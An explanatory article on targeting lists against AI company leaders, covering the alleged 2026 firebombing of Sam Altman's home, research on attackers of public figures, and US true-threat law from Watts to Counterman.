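# Targeting lists against AI company leaders: what the law allows, and what courts, platforms and companies can do

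## What are targeting lists, and why do they now concern AI companies?

A targeting list is a document that names people as opponents or enemies. Some lists include home addresses, and some urge readers to act against the people named. Americans have made lists of abortion doctors, judges, police officers and company heads for decades, and courts have had to decide when the author commits a crime and when the list is protected speech, however ugly. AI companies had little part in that history until 10 April 2026, when police in San Francisco arrested a man who, according to federal investigators, was carrying the names and addresses of people who run or invest in AI companies.

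### The attack of 10 April 2026

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the fullest official account of that morning. It is the sworn statement of Alexis Villalobos, an FBI agent in San Francisco who investigates domestic terrorism, and the government used it to ask a judge for an arrest warrant. It had to show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime, which is far less than a jury needs to convict. Its contents are allegations, and Villalobos stated that it leaves out some of what investigators know.

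The accused is Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. Villalobos alleges that he travelled to California and, at about 3:37 a.m., threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses owned by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The top of a driveway gate caught fire. Nobody reported an injury, and the thrower ran. At about five o'clock Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and seized incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

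Moreno-Gama apparently wrote all three parts of the document. In the first, he stated that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and that "if I am going to advocate for others to kill and commit crimes" he had to lead by example and show that he was sincere. This part also listed the names and addresses of apparent board members and chief executives of AI companies, and of investors. The second part discussed the danger he believed AI poses to humanity's survival. The third was a letter to Altman in case he lived, urging him to take his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself.

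Villalobos believes that Moreno-Gama emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the same day. This may be the most important fact in the complaint for the law on targeting lists, because the email would have shared the document with other people. However, Villalobos does not state whether the emailed version included the names and addresses. Villalobos also quotes the remark about advocating murder, but no passage in which Moreno-Gama asks someone to commit murder, so it is unclear from the complaint whether he invited anyone to attack the people on his list.

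### The charges and the defence

On 13 April, federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two offences. Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives carries between five and 20 years in prison. Possession of an unregistered firearm carries up to ten years. The firearm charge concerns a petrol bomb, because federal law counts an incendiary device as a "destructive device", and a destructive device as a firearm. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) repeats the allegation that he went to San Francisco to kill the chief executive, but neither offence requires proof of an intention to kill.

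The heavier counts are in state court (San Francisco District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). One attempted murder count concerns Altman and the other a security guard at the house (Hayek, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack*, 2026). Prosecutors also charged attempted arson, arson of a gate and several offences involving the incendiary device. For the events at OpenAI's building, they charged attempted arson of an occupied building, possession of flammable material and attempted criminal threats. The state penalties range from 19 years to life, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

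The District Attorney also alleges that Moreno-Gama came from Texas with a knife, a gun, ammunition and "a list of targets". That phrase is the prosecutors' own; Villalobos wrote only of names and addresses. Prosecutors did not charge Moreno-Gama with writing the list. Only one count, attempted criminal threats, punishes words, and prosecutors base it on the scene at headquarters, where he allegedly told the guards what he meant to do. The list can help show what he intended, but the charges announced in April don't require either court to decide whether the list itself was lawful speech.

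Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. At his first appearance in April, his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "clearly overcharged" and "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward said her client was in a mental health crisis and had no desire to harm anyone. She described him as a hard-working person who had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and she suggested prosecutors were trying to win Altman's favour. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. The judge granted Ward's request for an evaluation.

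The results came up in court on 8 July. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, a California procedure that lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward told reporters that the defence was not pursuing diversion for the moment, and that Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. He asked for more time, and the judge set the preliminary hearing, where a court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August 2026. He still faced the federal charges, on which he had first appeared in court on 1 May.

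The psychosis account is central to the state case because attempted murder in California requires a specific intention to kill. The document's statement about having killed or tried to kill Altman is unusually plain evidence of that intention, but a jury that accepts the defence's account could see the document as a symptom of psychosis.

### Other threats against AI companies

Two days after the petrol bomb, two people in their twenties allegedly opened fire on Altman's house from a car. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, counted this as the second attack on Altman in three days, but noted that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted him specifically. The shooting may have had nothing to do with AI. Earlier the same month, someone fired 13 times at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre project.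 The motive in that case is much clearer, because the shooter left a note that read "no data centers". The councillor held no position at any AI company.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, regularly reports threats to police departments across the country, according to Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing in The American Prospect. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and the Journal reported that the company's security staff had already been following several of the people whose conduct it reported to the police. Boguslaw's main complaint is that Anthropic also uses the same system to watch lawful protesters.

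One of those reports shows how hard it is to judge such threats from outside. A man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 semi-automatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic called the San Francisco police but declined to show officers the messages, citing internal policy, so they had only the company's description of the threat. When The San Francisco Standard reached the man, he said he was "just fucking around".

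The people at risk in these cases include many besides the chief executives who get most of the coverage. The state charges in San Francisco name a guard as a victim. The list in the complaint included board members and investors, and the alleged threat at OpenAI's doors was against anyone in the building. In late 2025, OpenAI had already locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat and told staff to take off their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Those precautions protect engineers and receptionists, few of whom have a guard at home.

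It is harder to measure how much the danger has grown than to document single incidents. Fortune (2025) described a survey of 620 chief security officers by the protection company Allied Universal, in which technology companies reported the highest threat levels for 2025. Allied Universal also said its business providing round-the-clock guards for executives grew by 30% in the two months after Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was killed in December 2024. The company has a commercial interest in these findings, and its sales figures are decent evidence that executives are frightened but weaker evidence of how many people mean them harm.

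### Who got the blame

Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman responded more gently in a blog post after the first attack. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI are justified, called for good-faith criticism, and asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics so that there would be "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

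Some social media posts supported the accusers' case. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press comment on the attack, describes activists who called Moreno-Gama a hero and compared him with Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with Thompson's murder. Moreno-Gama had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" before his arrest.

Posts of this kind are poor evidence about organised campaigns. Protesters affiliated with groups such as Stop AI, No AGI and Pause AI had spent the previous couple of years demonstrating outside the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Some broke the law, and in February 2025 police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of OpenAI's offices. That was civil disobedience, which is far less serious than throwing a petrol bomb, but these protesters are also accused of inspiring violence. Anyone who writes that a few named executives are gambling with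 the lives of everybody on earth gives readers a reason to hate those executives, and some of the executives' own colleagues would partly agree with the accusation. American courts deal with this problem by examining exactly what the speaker said and to whom.

### What the First Amendment covers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Supreme Court applies the same limit to states, cities and every other arm of government, including prosecutors, police and public universities. It does not bind private companies. A social network can delete a list of AI executives, a web host can drop the site that carries it, and an AI company can dismiss the employee who wrote it without raising a constitutional question, though contracts and employment law may still restrict them. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the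 Court held that the First Amendment did not bind even a private body running public access television channels in New York under the city's arrangements. The Constitution does apply to officials who pressure a company to remove what they could not ban themselves, a practice known as jawboning.

The First Amendment gives speech very wide protection against the government. It covers speech that is false, hateful or frightening, and it covers praise for violence, so the people who called Moreno-Gama a hero committed no crime by doing so. Only a few categories of speech are unprotected, and three matter for targeting lists: true threats, which are serious expressions that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence; incitement, which is speech intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so; and speech that is part of committing a crime, such as solicitation, which is seriously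 asking another person to carry out a particular offence. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about films of animal cruelty, the government asked the Supreme Court to recognise a new category by weighing the value of the speech against its harm, and the Court refused. Lists of enemies are not a category, and after *Stevens* a legislature cannot easily make them one. A prosecutor must therefore show that a particular list, in its setting, was a threat, an incitement or a step in a crime. A law that singles out other speech for its content can survive only if the government proves that it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it must.

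### Four kinds of list

The names on a list therefore do little to determine its legal treatment, because the same twenty names can appear in four kinds of document, and a court will approach each kind differently.

**A private planning list** is a set of names, perhaps with addresses and notes on daily habits, that its author shows to no one. Such a list probably could not threaten or incite anybody, and writing it is generally not a crime in itself. It can become evidence, however, if the author later takes steps toward an attack, such as buying kerosene. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court confirmed that the First Amendment does not stop prosecutors from using a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. The list also gives police a reason to warn the people on it, whatever happens in court. The paper that police took from Moreno-Gama would count as a private planning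 list if nobody else had seen the names.

**A list inside a call to violence** reaches readers with words that urge, or seem to urge, them to hurt the people on it. Whether the law protects it depends on those words. A vague wish that someone would deal with the heads of the AI companies one day may well remain protected, because incitement requires that the lawless action be imminent. A serious request to a particular reader to kill a particular person at a particular address looks like solicitation, which does not require imminence. Most real documents fall somewhere between these two examples. The emailed version of the San Francisco document could belong in this category, depending on whether the addresses went out with it and what the writer asked of readers in any passages advocating murder. The complaint leaves both points open.

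**A public list of accusations without addresses** is the most common type and has the strongest claim to legal protection. Examples include a web page that ranks AI executives by recklessness, or an open letter that names the investors it holds responsible for lost jobs. These are political arguments about powerful people, and a false statement of fact in them exposes the author to a defamation suit but to little else. The format can be more menacing than the content. After Thompson's killing, decks of playing cards showing other chief executives circulated on social media, and Glen Kucera of Allied Universal told Fortune that they had heightened the threat to executives. Even if Kucera was right, the cards are not a threat in the legal sense unless their makers conveyed an intention to do violence, and an anxious climate is not imminent lawless action. That distinction matters to critics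 of AI companies because nearly everything they publish about named people falls into this group.

**A bare compilation of addresses** contains no accusation and no call to do anything. It may be the most useful of the four kinds of list to an attacker while giving a prosecutor the least evidence. Publishing someone's private or identifying details without consent is called doxxing, but doxxing is not a category of unprotected speech, and a street address is often a true fact that anyone may lawfully know. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details of people they have no dealings with, trade in home addresses every day. A broker's file and an anonymous post headed "AI executives" could contain the same lines, and the only difference would be who chose the names and what they had in common. It is not possible to tell from the text of the list alone whether a court may infer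 a threat from the choice of names, or how much it should matter that someone on the list has already been attacked.

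## Do published lists lead to violence?

Some attackers write lists of targets before they strike, but there is little direct evidence either way on whether a list published by someone else makes an attack more likely. Researchers know a fair amount about what attackers did beforehand and how people react to threats and exposure online, but they can seldom observe a stranger reading a list and acting on it.

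### What attackers did beforehand

The main source is the Exceptional Case Study Project, which the Secret Service ran from 1992 to 1997 with the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, according to the Office of Justice Programs. The researchers tried to find everyone known to have attacked a prominent public official or public figure in the United States since 1949, along with people who had got close to a target intending to attack. The Secret Service counted 83 people and 73 incidents up to 1995. Fein and Vossekuil's *Assassination in the United States* (1999) reports the results, including how these people chose their targets, how they planned and whom they told.

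None of those who carried out an attack had first sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that it is a myth that people who make explicit threats pose the greatest risk, according to Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin*. That finding is a reason to be cautious about treating the author of a menacing public list as the most likely attacker. But it covers only direct threats to the target or the police, so an attacker who told friends, or emailed a document to acquaintances as Moreno-Gama allegedly did, would count as having made no threat.

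Attackers commonly considered several targets before settling on one. This is the closest the project comes to evidence of private lists, but a person can weigh up several targets without writing any of them down, so the finding doesn't show how many attackers made lists. An attacker may need little help choosing a target. A researcher recalled in KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011) that one man picked the vice president because he had read enough books about assassination to know that nobody had tried to assassinate a sitting one, and he thought historians might give him a whole chapter.

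Many of the 83 had serious mental health problems at some point: 44% had a history of depression, 43% had a history of delusional ideas, and 21% had heard voices. But illness rarely stopped them from choosing and planning. Of the attackers who went to trial, only John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan, was found not guilty by reason of insanity, according to Reason.

Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, and Molly Amman, an FBI agent, later repeated the exercise for 1995 to 2015. They found 56 attacks, by 58 people on 58 victims, and believed this was probably every case in the period. In Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, Meloy wrote that the most striking result was that almost none of the attackers wanted fame, which had driven the man who chose the vice president. Only about 5% had directly threatened the target first. Ontic sells software to corporate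 security teams, but the study itself appeared in an academic journal.

Both projects tried to include every known case, but they looked only at people who attacked or came close. Even if half of all attackers kept a list of enemies, researchers couldn't tell whether keeping one is a warning sign without knowing how many harmless people do the same, and nobody has counted them. The first project is also a poor guide to lists on the web, because its cases end in 1995, when few Americans were online.

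### The Minnesota shootings

In the early hours of 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter went to the homes of two Democratic state legislators in Minnesota, disguised as a police officer and driving a fake squad car. He killed Melissa Hortman, the party's leader in the state House, and her husband Mark, and wounded Senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette. An FBI affidavit alleged that he had also gone to two other legislators' homes that night. Officers found notebooks with the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, and notes on data brokers.

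Boelter wrote his list himself, for private planning. The people on it held public office, so he could have collected their names without help. A ban on publishing lists of enemies would probably have made no difference. Restricting the sale of addresses might have slowed him down, and attacks like his have prompted laws that shield officials' home addresses.

Boelter pleaded guilty in federal court on 11 June 2026, under a deal that would spare him execution, according to *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker and her husband pleads guilty to murder* (Kuznia, Rose and Romine, 2026). On 23 July the judge gave him two life terms plus 40 years, according to *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life* (WTOP News, 2026). He also faced murder and attempted murder charges in state court, where the case had been on hold until the federal one finished. A spokesperson for the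 county prosecutor said the federal deal would not affect the state charges (Johnson, 2026, *Feds won't seek death penalty in plea deal*).

### The killing of Brian Thompson

In the Thompson case, the lists came after the violence. Luigi Mangione shot UnitedHealthcare's chief executive outside a Manhattan hotel on 4 December 2024, after trailing him to the company's investor conference. According to the federal complaint, Mangione wrote in a notebook that his target was the insurance industry and discussed killing an insurance chief executive at such a conference. He seems to have chosen the industry first, then an event where one of its leaders would appear. Public lists of other executives, including the "Most Wanted CEOs" playing cards, followed within weeks.

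The killing is therefore no evidence that public lists cause attacks, though it may be evidence of imitation, which is a different danger. Online groups portrayed Mangione as a folk hero, and Moreno-Gama's talk of "Luigi-ing" executives appears to mean that he took a famous murder as his model. He could have learned about that murder from any newspaper. Mangione has rejected the role of hero, calling the admiration "both unwarranted and misplaced" in a letter to the court on 5 December 2026, according to *Luigi Mangione Says He Is ‘Not A Hero’ As He Proposes Sentence* (Percival and Miller, 2026).

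The prosecutions are unfinished. In January 2026 a federal judge, Margaret Garnett, dismissed the murder and firearms counts against Luigi Mangione, which ruled out a death sentence (JURIST, *New York judge drops death penalty for Luigi Mangione*, 2026). Those counts required an underlying "crime of violence", and Garnett held that the federal stalking offence did not qualify. Prosecutors in Boelter's case faced a similar difficulty, because their underlying charge was also stalking. Two stalking counts against Mangione remained, each carrying up to life in prison. He pleaded guilty to both on 14 August and admitted in court that he had shot Thompson.

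Garnett is due to sentence him on 18 December 2026. Prosecutors want a life sentence, the federal guideline range is 24 to 30 years, and the defence has asked for no more than 25 years.

Judge Gregory Carro indefinitely postponed the state murder trial, which was due to start on 8 September, after the federal plea. New York gives defendants unusually strong protection against a second prosecution over the same events, as News 12's *Luigi Mangione’s state murder trial postponed indefinitely amid double jeopardy fight* (2026) explains, and a guilty plea in federal court can bar a state case. Mangione's lawyers argue that the stalking and the murder were one criminal episode. Prosecutors replied that murder "has nothing to do" with the stalking charges, according to Scannell, del Valle and Brown (2026), in *State prosecutors argue Luigi Mangione’s ‘different crimes’ mean double jeopardy doesn’t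 apply*. They also argue that the murder law is meant to prevent a different kind of harm, Law360's *DA Pans Mangione's Double Jeopardy Bid In NY Murder Case* reports. Carro has set a hearing for 10 December. He dismissed two terrorism counts in September 2025, which left second-degree murder as the most serious state charge. Mangione has pleaded not guilty to the state charges.

### Threats, fear and withdrawal

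There is much better evidence that public exposure leads to abuse than that it leads to attacks. In 2021, *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. It found that 15% had received death threats and 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, while six people, just under 2%, said they had been physically attacked. Because the scientists chose whether to respond, the survey probably overstates how common these experiences were.

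Elected officials describe something similar. In a 2024 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, 43% of state legislators said they had experienced threats in the previous three years. About four in ten local officeholders said abuse had made them less willing to run again or seek higher office. This harms public life even if nobody carries out a threat.

Federal judges have the longest record of threats and attacks. The US Marshals Service, which protects them, counted 224 serious threats in the 2021 fiscal year and 457 in 2023. Attackers murdered four federal judges between 1979 and 2011, the last in a shooting aimed at a member of Congress. Relatives have also died in attacks on judges' homes, so a count of murdered judges understates the danger, but killings are still far rarer than threats.

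These figures do not isolate the effect of a list, because the surveys do not separate people whose details were published from people who were only well known. A scientist who appears on television becomes a target for abuse whether or not they are on a list.

Peter Snyder and colleagues studied doxxing in *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (2017). They built software to detect files exposing people's personal details and ran it on 1.7 million text files, collected from three websites over about 13 weeks. About 0.3% of the files were doxxes. The researchers found that social media accounts mentioned in those files were more likely to close than typical accounts. Victims closed or restricted their accounts less often after the social networks introduced new measures against abuse.

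This is decent evidence that doxxing drives people offline, because it includes a comparison with ordinary accounts and does not depend on victims' memories. But it is not an experiment, and people who get doxxed may already be in a quarrel that would have led them to close their accounts anyway. A closed account also doesn't show whether a stranger came to the victim's home.

These studies support a fairly confident prediction that AI company staff whose names and addresses appear under a hostile heading will receive unpleasant messages, and that some will stop speaking in public or leave the field. There is no comparable basis for estimating how many would be physically attacked.

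### Why causation is hard to show

Attacks on public figures are so rare that even a large effect from publishing a list would be hard to detect. Meloy and Amman's 56 cases in 21 years come to fewer than three a year. Suppose that 10,000 Americans are prominent enough to count as public figures, and that someone publishes the names of 100 of them, chosen at random. At the ordinary rate, someone on that list would be attacked about once every 40 years. If publication doubled the danger, that would become about once every 20 years. Nobody could detect the difference by watching the list for two or three years, and one attack in the first month would prove very little. The rate of attacks may well have risen since 2015, but only a large rise would change this conclusion.

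Pooling hundreds of lists would give researchers more attacks to study, but it would not by itself show whether the lists caused them. List makers pick people who are already famous, powerful or hated, and these are the people an attacker is most likely to think of without a list. Listed executives could therefore suffer more attacks than unlisted ones even if nobody had read the lists. A fair test would compare them with equally prominent and disliked people who were left off, but researchers would probably struggle to find enough of them.

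Attackers also use other sources of information. Boelter used his notebooks and commercial websites, and Mangione used a corporate event. When investigators find a published list on an attacker's computer, it may have given him the idea, saved him a little research, or been one of dozens of pages about a person he had already chosen. The attacker's own account may not settle the question, since he may be dead, ill, or eager to blame somebody else.

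The strongest evidence that a list led to violence would be an attack on an obscure person whose name the attacker could hardly have found anywhere else. The murders of abortion doctors in the 1990s, after "wanted" posters had named them, are stronger evidence than any of the recent cases, partly because few people outside the doctors' own towns would have known who they were.

The same reasoning suggests that a published list probably adds little to the risk for Sam Altman, whose name any hostile reader already knows. It could add more for a safety researcher, board member or minor investor whom that reader might otherwise never have heard of. This is an inference from how attackers choose targets, and no one has tested it.

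Low base rates also make it hard to show that a list is safe. The fact that nobody on it has come to harm is weak evidence, because most lists would have that record even if they were dangerous. Criminal law does not have to wait for better data. The Supreme Court leaves true threats unprotected partly to protect people from the fear of violence, and a prosecutor who charges a threat does not have to show that anyone carried it out.

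## When is speech about a named person a criminal threat?

The government can punish a threat only if it is a "true threat", a term the Supreme Court defined in four cases over 54 years. The early decisions were mostly about what the words conveyed to listeners, while the later ones were about what the speaker had to understand to be punished.

### From Watts to Counterman

In August 1966, 18-year-old Robert Watts told a protest against the Vietnam War in Washington that he was due to report for an army medical and was not going. He said that if anyone ever put a rifle in his hands, the first man he would want in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. Prosecutors charged him under the statute against threatening the president, but the Supreme Court threw out his conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969). The Court called the remark crude political hyperbole because he made it during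 a political debate, it was conditional, and the other protesters laughed.

Taken literally, Watts's words named a target and a weapon, so after his case courts could no longer rely on literal meaning alone. The government had to prove a "true" threat, and courts had to consider context in deciding whether it had done so.

In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor defined a true threat as a statement meant to convey a serious intention to commit "an act of unlawful violence" against a particular person or group. The speaker need not plan to carry out the violence, because the ban on threats also protects people from fear and the disruption it causes. Virginia had convicted three men under a law against burning a cross in order to intimidate. Two had tried to burn one on a black neighbour's lawn, and the third, Barry Black, had organised a Ku Klux Klan rally on private land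 with the owner's permission. Jacob Sullum, an editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, recounts these facts in *Why the Courts Will 86 the Flagrantly Unconstitutional Charges Against James Comey* (2026).

Virginia could therefore punish cross burning meant to intimidate, but O'Connor and three other justices rejected a clause that let a jury infer that intention from the burning cross alone. Few symbols in American history are more menacing than a burning cross, so the same reasoning surely bars a jury from inferring an intention to intimidate from a list of names alone.

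The next case, *Elonis v. United States* (2015), concerned the speaker's state of mind. Anthony Elonis, who had lost his job at a Pennsylvania amusement park, posted on Facebook about killing his estranged wife and hinted at violence at the park, presenting some of the posts as rap lyrics. A jury convicted him on four counts, and he received 44 months in prison. The jurors had to decide only whether a reasonable person would expect readers to take the posts as serious threats. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough under the federal threat statute, because a crime normally requires "awareness of some wrongdoing". A speaker has that awareness if he means to threaten or knows that readers will see a threat. The Court did not decide whether recklessness is also enough, and it did not address the First Amendment. In 2016 an appeals court let the conviction stand because it decided that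 the jury would have convicted Elonis anyway.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) dealt with the constitutional question. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he did not know. Many were ordinary, some suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to "Die". She feared for her safety. A Colorado jury convicted him of stalking under a test that did not consider whether he understood his messages as threatening, and the court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

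Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that the First Amendment requires proof that the speaker had some subjective understanding that his statements were threatening, and that recklessness is sufficient. The state must show that he "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view his communications as threatening violence. Kagan's main reason was that people who fear a court will misread them may "swallow words that are in fact not true threats". The law therefore leaves some frightening speech unpunished so that lawful speakers don't silence themselves. Colorado's appeals court ordered a new trial in 2024.

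The vote was 7–2, according to SCOTUSblog's *Counterman v. Colorado*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined in part by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the majority that recklessness was enough for a stalking case like Counterman's. But she would not have extended that rule to threat prosecutions generally, and she thought it inconsistent with precedent and history, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. National Review adds that she might have required intent to threaten. A published list is much closer to the cases she was worried about than to Counterman's, because its author may speak once, to the public, and never contact the people named. Still, four justices joined Kagan's majority opinion, so recklessness is the constitutional rule for lists too.

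Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have upheld the conviction. According to The Federal Docket, a legal blog, she argued that courts apply objective tests to obscenity, fighting words and misleading advertising, and she saw no reason to give threats more protection. Private citizens can also win defamation suits under an objective standard. On this view, the law excludes threats from protection because of what they do to the victim, and a victim's fear is the same whatever the speaker had in mind. According to the Federalist Society, Thomas also wrote separately to object to the majority's reliance on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 libel case that protects criticism of officials.

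### The test as two questions

A prosecutor now has to prove that a reasonable recipient who knew the circumstances would take the words as a serious expression of an intention to commit unlawful violence, whatever the speaker privately meant. The prosecutor must also prove that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he knew of a substantial risk that people would take his words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway. Neither requirement depends on whether he actually planned any violence.

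Courts often use several factors to answer the first question, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia lists in *Accountability Now USA v. Griess* (2026). They include how the recipient and other listeners reacted, whether the threat was conditional, and whether the speaker sent it directly to the victim. Judges also consider whether the speaker had said similar things to the victim before and whether the victim had reason to think the speaker was violent. Several of these factors help the person behind a typical public list, who posts it for anyone to read and has no history with the people on it.

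The questions can have different answers, as in the case of the man who told Claude that he had a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". His phrase is nearly the one Watts used, but without the condition, the rally or the laughter, and someone who read it without context could reasonably take it seriously. The second question would be harder for a prosecutor, since a man typing to a chatbot may not have imagined that any person would read the message. His explanation that he was not serious would not be a complete defence, because someone who tells a joke knowing that it is likely to terrify its target is reckless.

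### The federal threat statute

The main federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 875(c), makes it a crime to send, across state or national borders, a communication containing a threat to kidnap or injure another person. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine, or both.

Federal appeals courts publish model instructions that judges can adapt for juries. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Transmission of a Threat to Kidnap or Injure*, written for courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, the government must prove four elements:

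- The defendant knowingly transmitted a communication.
- It contained a threat to kidnap or injure a particular person or group.
- The defendant meant it as a threat or knew that others would view it as one.
- It travelled in interstate or foreign commerce.

The last element is easy to satisfy. In one case, a call between two people in Tennessee counted because it passed through a server in Louisiana, and the caller did not have to know about the server. The threat does not have to reach its target either, so a threat against an executive posted on an obscure forum could qualify even if the executive never saw it. But somebody has to transmit it, so a private planning list falls outside this statute.

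The third element is less settled. *Counterman* set a constitutional minimum, and Congress can require more. In *United States v. Sheikh* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that recklessness is also enough under the statute. The Sixth Circuit has not decided the point, and its model instruction still requires purpose or knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *Transmitting a Communication Containing a Threat to Kidnap or Injure*, has the same requirement and covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Its wording dates from 2015, eight years before *Counterman*, and judges don't have to follow it. If they do, an author who recklessly publishes a menacing list would be harder to convict in San Francisco than in Chicago.

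### Threats against groups, and threats that others will act

O'Connor's definition covers a threat against a "group of individuals", but she did not say how large or loosely defined the group can be. In August 2025, Desiree Segari posted TikTok videos about a group as broad as MAGA supporters. She announced a "new movement" called "see MAGA, shoot MAGA", told viewers to get their guns, and shaped her hand into a pistol as she described meeting somebody in a MAGA hat. A Florida jury convicted her under section 875(c).

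Judge Kathryn Mizelle let the verdict stand. *"See MAGA, Shoot MAGA" in TikTok Video Was Criminally Punishable Threat*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, excerpts her opinion. Segari had argued that the statute protects only a single, identifiable person, and that supporters of a political movement are too vague a target. Mizelle replied that a statute's singular nouns normally include the plural, and that Segari had told viewers to recognise targets by their hats. By Segari's logic, she wrote, a Klan member could post a call to shoot black people on sight and win an acquittal before the jury deliberated.

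Most courts agree with Mizelle. The Volokh Conspiracy also quotes *United States v. Hussaini* (2022), in which a Florida judge could find only one decision that disagreed. In that case, *United States v. Baker* (1995), a Michigan judge dismissed charges against a student who had emailed violent fantasies about girls to a friend. The friend had apparently enjoyed them, so nobody in the conversation was afraid. *Baker* is weak authority for the idea that threats must name someone, because the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason.

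This dispute hardly matters for a targeting list, because the list names its targets. It matters more for a post about "everyone who works on AI", which covers tens of thousands of people. A jury could still find that post to be a threat under *Segari*, particularly if the author explained how to identify those people.

The argument about who will carry out the violence is harder, and it directly affects targeting lists. Federal prosecutors allege that a man named Murfin posted on X between July and October 2025 that "Every ICE agent needs shot between the eyes" and that citizens should be gunning down these agents, who work for the federal immigration enforcement agency. Murfin did not say that he would shoot anyone. He argued that the indictment had to fail because the posts were not incitement.

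The Volokh Conspiracy's *Posts Such As "Every Ice Gestapo Needs Too Be Shot"* reports that Judge Gregory Frizzell of Oklahoma refused to dismiss the case. He held that a reasonable jury could find true threats in the posts, and that a threat need not be imminent. The ruling did not decide guilt. Frizzell relied on *United States v. Dillard* (2015), in which the Tenth Circuit held that a defendant can't escape liability by "couching a threat in terms of 'someone' committing an act of violence".

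The argument for this rule is that an agent who reads that agents will be shot is no less afraid because the author left out the word "I". The Tenth Circuit has also pointed out that an online post may reach readers willing to do what the author only describes. The argument against the rule is that "someone should shoot them" is usually advocacy, which the First Amendment protects unless it amounts to incitement. If prosecutors can relabel that advocacy as a threat, they can largely avoid having to prove that it was meant to incite imminent violence.

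The court in *Dillard* sensibly limited its rule to words that a reasonable recipient could read as a veiled threat of violence "by the defendant". Writing that a colleague will visit an executive tonight conveys an intention that the writer shares, but writing that the executive deserves whatever is coming does not. Segari's "that's what we do" is fairly close to the first example, because she included herself among the people who would shoot. Murfin's alleged posts are nearer the middle, and a jury applying *Dillard* would have to decide whether he was announcing violence or only wishing for it.

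### The "86 47" cases

Two disputes over the number "8647" show how much context can change the result. "Eighty-six" is old restaurant slang for refusing to serve a customer or throwing something out, though people occasionally use it to mean "kill". The "47" refers to Donald Trump, the 47th president.

The group Accountability Now runs a round-the-clock demonstration in Washington calling for Trump's impeachment. On 27 May 2026 police told a volunteer to take down the group's "8647" flag, calling it a threat against the president. Judge Randolph Moss ruled on 29 June that the flag was protected speech. It showed stars but no weapons, nooses or skulls, and it hung among signs that read "IMPEACH. CONVICT. REMOVE." When Secret Service officers asked about it earlier that month, the volunteer said she wanted Trump "to live forever and rot in jail".

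The government's best evidence was the danger of political violence at the time. The Secret Service had investigated more than 1,300 uses of the phrase, and there had been a shooting near the White House three days before the police came. Moss accepted that political violence was a serious problem but held that it did not change the meaning of this flag, especially as the government had not shown that the phrase had played a part in any violence. By the same reasoning, the firebombing of Sam Altman's house would not make every later written attack on AI executives a threat. Moss's ruling is a limited precedent. It came from one trial judge in a dispute over a demonstration permit, and he decided it on the first question alone, though he thought the group would probably also win on the speaker's state of mind.

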